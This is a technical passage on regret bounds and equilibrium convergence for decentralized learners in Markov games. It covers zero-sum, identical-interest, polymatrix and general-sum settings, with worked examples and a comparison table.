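Weak regret avoids the problem because it only compares the learner's reward with the value of the game. In the lock game, the opponent could also redraw the secret bits, leaving the learner almost no chance of the high reward, so this value is low and easy to match.

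In general, Tian and colleagues achieve weak regret of order K^(2/3). Their method keeps a value estimate for each state and loss estimates for the learner's own actions, so neither its memory use nor its regret bound depends on the opponent's number of actions. It can therefore treat several opponents as one, and regret is then measured against the payoff the learner could secure if they all colluded.

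A parameter G sets how strongly the method favours recent samples. Up to factors that depend on the game, the bound is √(GK) + K/G, where K is the number of episodes. A related rule for self-play uses G = 1, but that makes the second term K. Choosing G = K^(1/3) makes both terms K^(2/3).

A learner can have no weak regret even if it fails to exploit an opponent who plays badly. In the matching-pennies example, even mixing has no weak regret, although player 2 always favours action 1. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark between the Nash value and the value of the best fixed policy, called the empirical Nash value. It is the value of a game in which the opponent, at each state, may use only the policies it used there. In the example this is 0.2, because always playing action 1 earns at least that much in every episode. Against a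 fixed opponent, the empirical Nash value equals the value of the best fixed policy.

The method has regret of order √K against a fixed opponent and K^(2/3) in the worst case, with intermediate rates for opponents who change moderately. It adapts without requiring advance knowledge of how much the opponent will change.

The later paper *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods of this kind do worse against changing opponents. Suppose the learner's loss in a state is 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the loss never rises above 0.01, so the estimates passed back to earlier rounds add up to less than 100 over those last episodes, while the learner loses 10,000. Forgetting old samples faster reduces this lag but makes the estimates noisier. Over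 K episodes, with a memory of W episodes, the total error is about W from lag and K/√W from noise, and the two balance at K^(2/3).

The new method achieves √K regret in the worst case. It keeps a large collection of candidate value tables, each with its own policies. It scores every candidate by the total loss over an episode, but mixes the candidates' policies differently at each state to keep the predictions consistent from round to round. The method is inefficient because the number of candidates can reach (HK + 1)ˢ for S states. With ten states, two rounds per episode and 1,000 episodes, that is about 10³³. Finding an efficient method with the same regret is still an open problem.

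| Benchmark | Average payoff in the example | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the game | 0 | K^(2/3) with an efficient method, √K with an exponentially slow one |
| Empirical Nash value | 0.2 | √K with the exponentially slow method |
| Best fixed policy in hindsight | 0.5 | At least √(2ᴴK) or K, whichever is smaller, in the worst game |

A lone player in an episodic game can choose a method whose average payoff against any opponent will approach at least the value of the game. No method can guarantee the payoff of the best fixed policy in hindsight unless the episodes are short or the opponent is restricted. The theorems for decentralized Q-learning and ARTD give a lone player a weaker guarantee, because they don't limit its losses to an opponent who never settles on a policy.

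Stale values could be a problem for decentralized Q-learning too. If its slow step size is 1/c after c visits to a state, its value estimate for that state is a running average. If the opponent plays badly in that state for a million visits and then improves, the estimate will take about another million visits to move halfway to a new fixed target.

Tian and colleagues' method has low regret, but Sayin and colleagues point out that Tian's paper doesn't prove convergence when both players use the method. A player who wants protection against every opponent may therefore need a different rule from a player who expects the opponent to use the same rule.

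### Players who share the same rewards

In an identical-interest game, all players receive the same reward. Donmez and colleagues prove that the actor-dual-critic rule also works in these games, with any number of players. The players don't need to know whether their game is identical-interest or two-player zero-sum. The limit on the Nash gap and the condition on transitions are the same as in the zero-sum theorem.

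The zero-sum proof relies on each stage game having a single value, so it fails when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose two players both get 1 if they both choose action 1, 2 if they both choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, and there is a third equilibrium in which each player chooses action 1 with probability 2/3 and expects to get 2/3. A tiny change in the players' guesses about later rounds could make them switch from an equilibrium worth 1 to one worth 2. Value iteration can therefore magnify a small difference instead of shrinking it.

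The new proof uses the fact that the players share a common payoff, so everybody gains when one player shifts its policy towards actions that give it a higher payoff. If the players had exact estimates and updated their policies one at a time, the common payoff would never fall. They update simultaneously and their estimates are noisy, so it can fall a little, but Donmez and colleagues show that these falls eventually become negligible.

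A step towards the epsilon-greedy response never lowers the player's payoff by its own estimates, because that response is the best policy that respects the floor on action probabilities, and the stored policy always respects the floor too. A step towards a softmax response can lower the estimated payoff. For example, if the player estimates that its two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the stored policy chooses the better one 90% of the time, the stored policy's expected payoff is 0.9, while that of softmax at temperature 1 is only 0.73.

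The rest of the argument tracks the stage-game payoffs implied by the players' value estimates. Let xₖ be the strongest downward pull on any of these payoffs in round k, written as a negative number. It satisfies

xₖ₊₁ ≥ γ × (average of x₀, …, xₖ) + error,

where the error tends to zero. Because γ is below 1, the downward pulls fade, and the total amount by which any payoff can still fall tends to zero. A bounded number with this property must converge. Once the stage games have settled, the players are in effect playing fictitious play in fixed identical-interest games, where it converges to an equilibrium.

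This requires more careful step sizes than the zero-sum theorem. With a fast critic's step of k^(−ρ) and an actor's step of k^(−σ), the extra conditions are

σ ≥ 3ρ/2 and ρ + σ > 3/2.

The first keeps the effect of the other players' changing policies below the sampling noise. The second is needed because the errors in the action estimates shrink like k^(−(ρ − 1/2)), each actor step multiplies them by k^(−σ), and the product must shrink faster than the slow critic's step of 1/k. Since σ must be below 1, ρ has to lie between 1/2 and 2/3.

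The proof seems to have a gap in how it handles the players' disagreement. Donmez and colleagues state that the difference between the players' value estimates shrinks like 1/k, but under their update equation an old difference may shrink much more slowly, like k^(−(1−γ)). The argument appears to work if σ is also larger than γ. That holds in their experiments, where σ is 0.95 and γ is 0.8, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the actor would have to update almost as slowly as the slow critic.

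Even then the bound on the downward pulls shrinks very slowly. With ρ = 0.6, as in the experiments, it is of order k^(−0.05), up to a logarithmic factor. Halving k^(−0.05) takes about a million times as many rounds.

The simulation results are far better than that. In random games with three players, three states and three actions each, the Nash gap, averaged over ten trials, fell below the limit of 0.1 within ten million rounds. An existing method for identical-interest games did about as well. But a small gap doesn't mean the players found the best outcome, since the equilibrium worth 1 in the example with two matches also has a gap of zero.

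### Networks and general-sum games

Some games with more than two players keep enough of the zero-sum structure for learning to converge. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour in a network and uses the same action in all of them. If all the players' payoffs always add up to zero, the game as a whole is zero-sum, even though two neighbours may both gain from their own game. Donmez and colleagues report that Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar proved convergence for a Markov version of these games in 2023. The zero total is essential. The three-player example behind Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem also has separate pairwise interactions, but its payoffs don't have a constant sum.

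In a general-sum game, the players' rewards need not be related. Finding a Nash equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, a result for which Donmez and colleagues cite Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023). Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. Finding an equilibrium is hard even when the whole game is known, so the difficulty doesn't come from limited information. It also limits learning rules, because if simple players reached equilibrium quickly in every game, one could find equilibria efficiently by simulating them. Regret testing doesn't contradict this, because its guarantee for all two-player matrix games allows enormous running times.

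Much of the work on general-sum games therefore aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over the players' joint behaviour from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed alternative. If every player has low strong regret, their joint behaviour, averaged over time, approximates such an equilibrium. Unlike in two-player zero-sum matrix games, their individual average policies need not be close to a Nash equilibrium.

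### Separate states, or one bit of communication

Strong regret is hard to keep low partly because an opponent can interfere with the learner's transitions, as in the combination lock. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, studies games in which players can't affect each other's transitions. Each player has its own state, which depends only on its own earlier states and actions, but its reward may depend on every player's states and actions. Wireless transmitters that share a channel are one example. A player sees its own state and reward but not the other players' states.

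Each player maximises its average reward per round. When the other players' policies are fixed, this average is, in the long run, linear in the fraction of time the player spends in each of its own state-action pairs. The Markov game therefore becomes a one-shot game in which each player chooses these fractions. A player doesn't know at first which fractions it can achieve, so it estimates its transition probabilities as it plays and updates its policy every round.

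If all the players use this method, each player's average regret against any fixed policy shrinks as T^(−1/2) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, after an initial period. This gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The time required depends on how long each player takes to cover its own states. With ten players and ten states each, each player has to cover ten states rather than ten billion joint ones. The policies themselves converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium only under a further condition called variational stability, which makes the equilibrium unique.

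Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let the players communicate so that they can find a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. Each player sees the shared state and its own rewards. While exploring, the players try deterministic policies at random, and each broadcasts one bit, "content" or "discontent". A player that could gain more than its tolerance by changing policy always signals discontent. Any other player signals content with a probability that rises with its own payoff.

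In the coordination game with matches worth 1 and 2, suppose each player signals content with probability 1 at the better match and 0.1 at the worse one. Both players signal content every time they try the better match, about once in a hundred tries at the worse one, and never after a mismatch. They count these unanimous signals and commit to the joint policy that received the most. Under mild conditions, the expected welfare they lose compared with the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from approximation errors.

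This method selects equilibria in general-sum games, but essentially by exhaustive search. Two players with two actions in each of ten states have about a million joint deterministic policies. The method is also of little use in zero-sum games that need mixed policies. In matching pennies, the loser at any pair of pure actions could gain 2 by switching, so the two players are never both content unless they tolerate a loss as large as the game allows.
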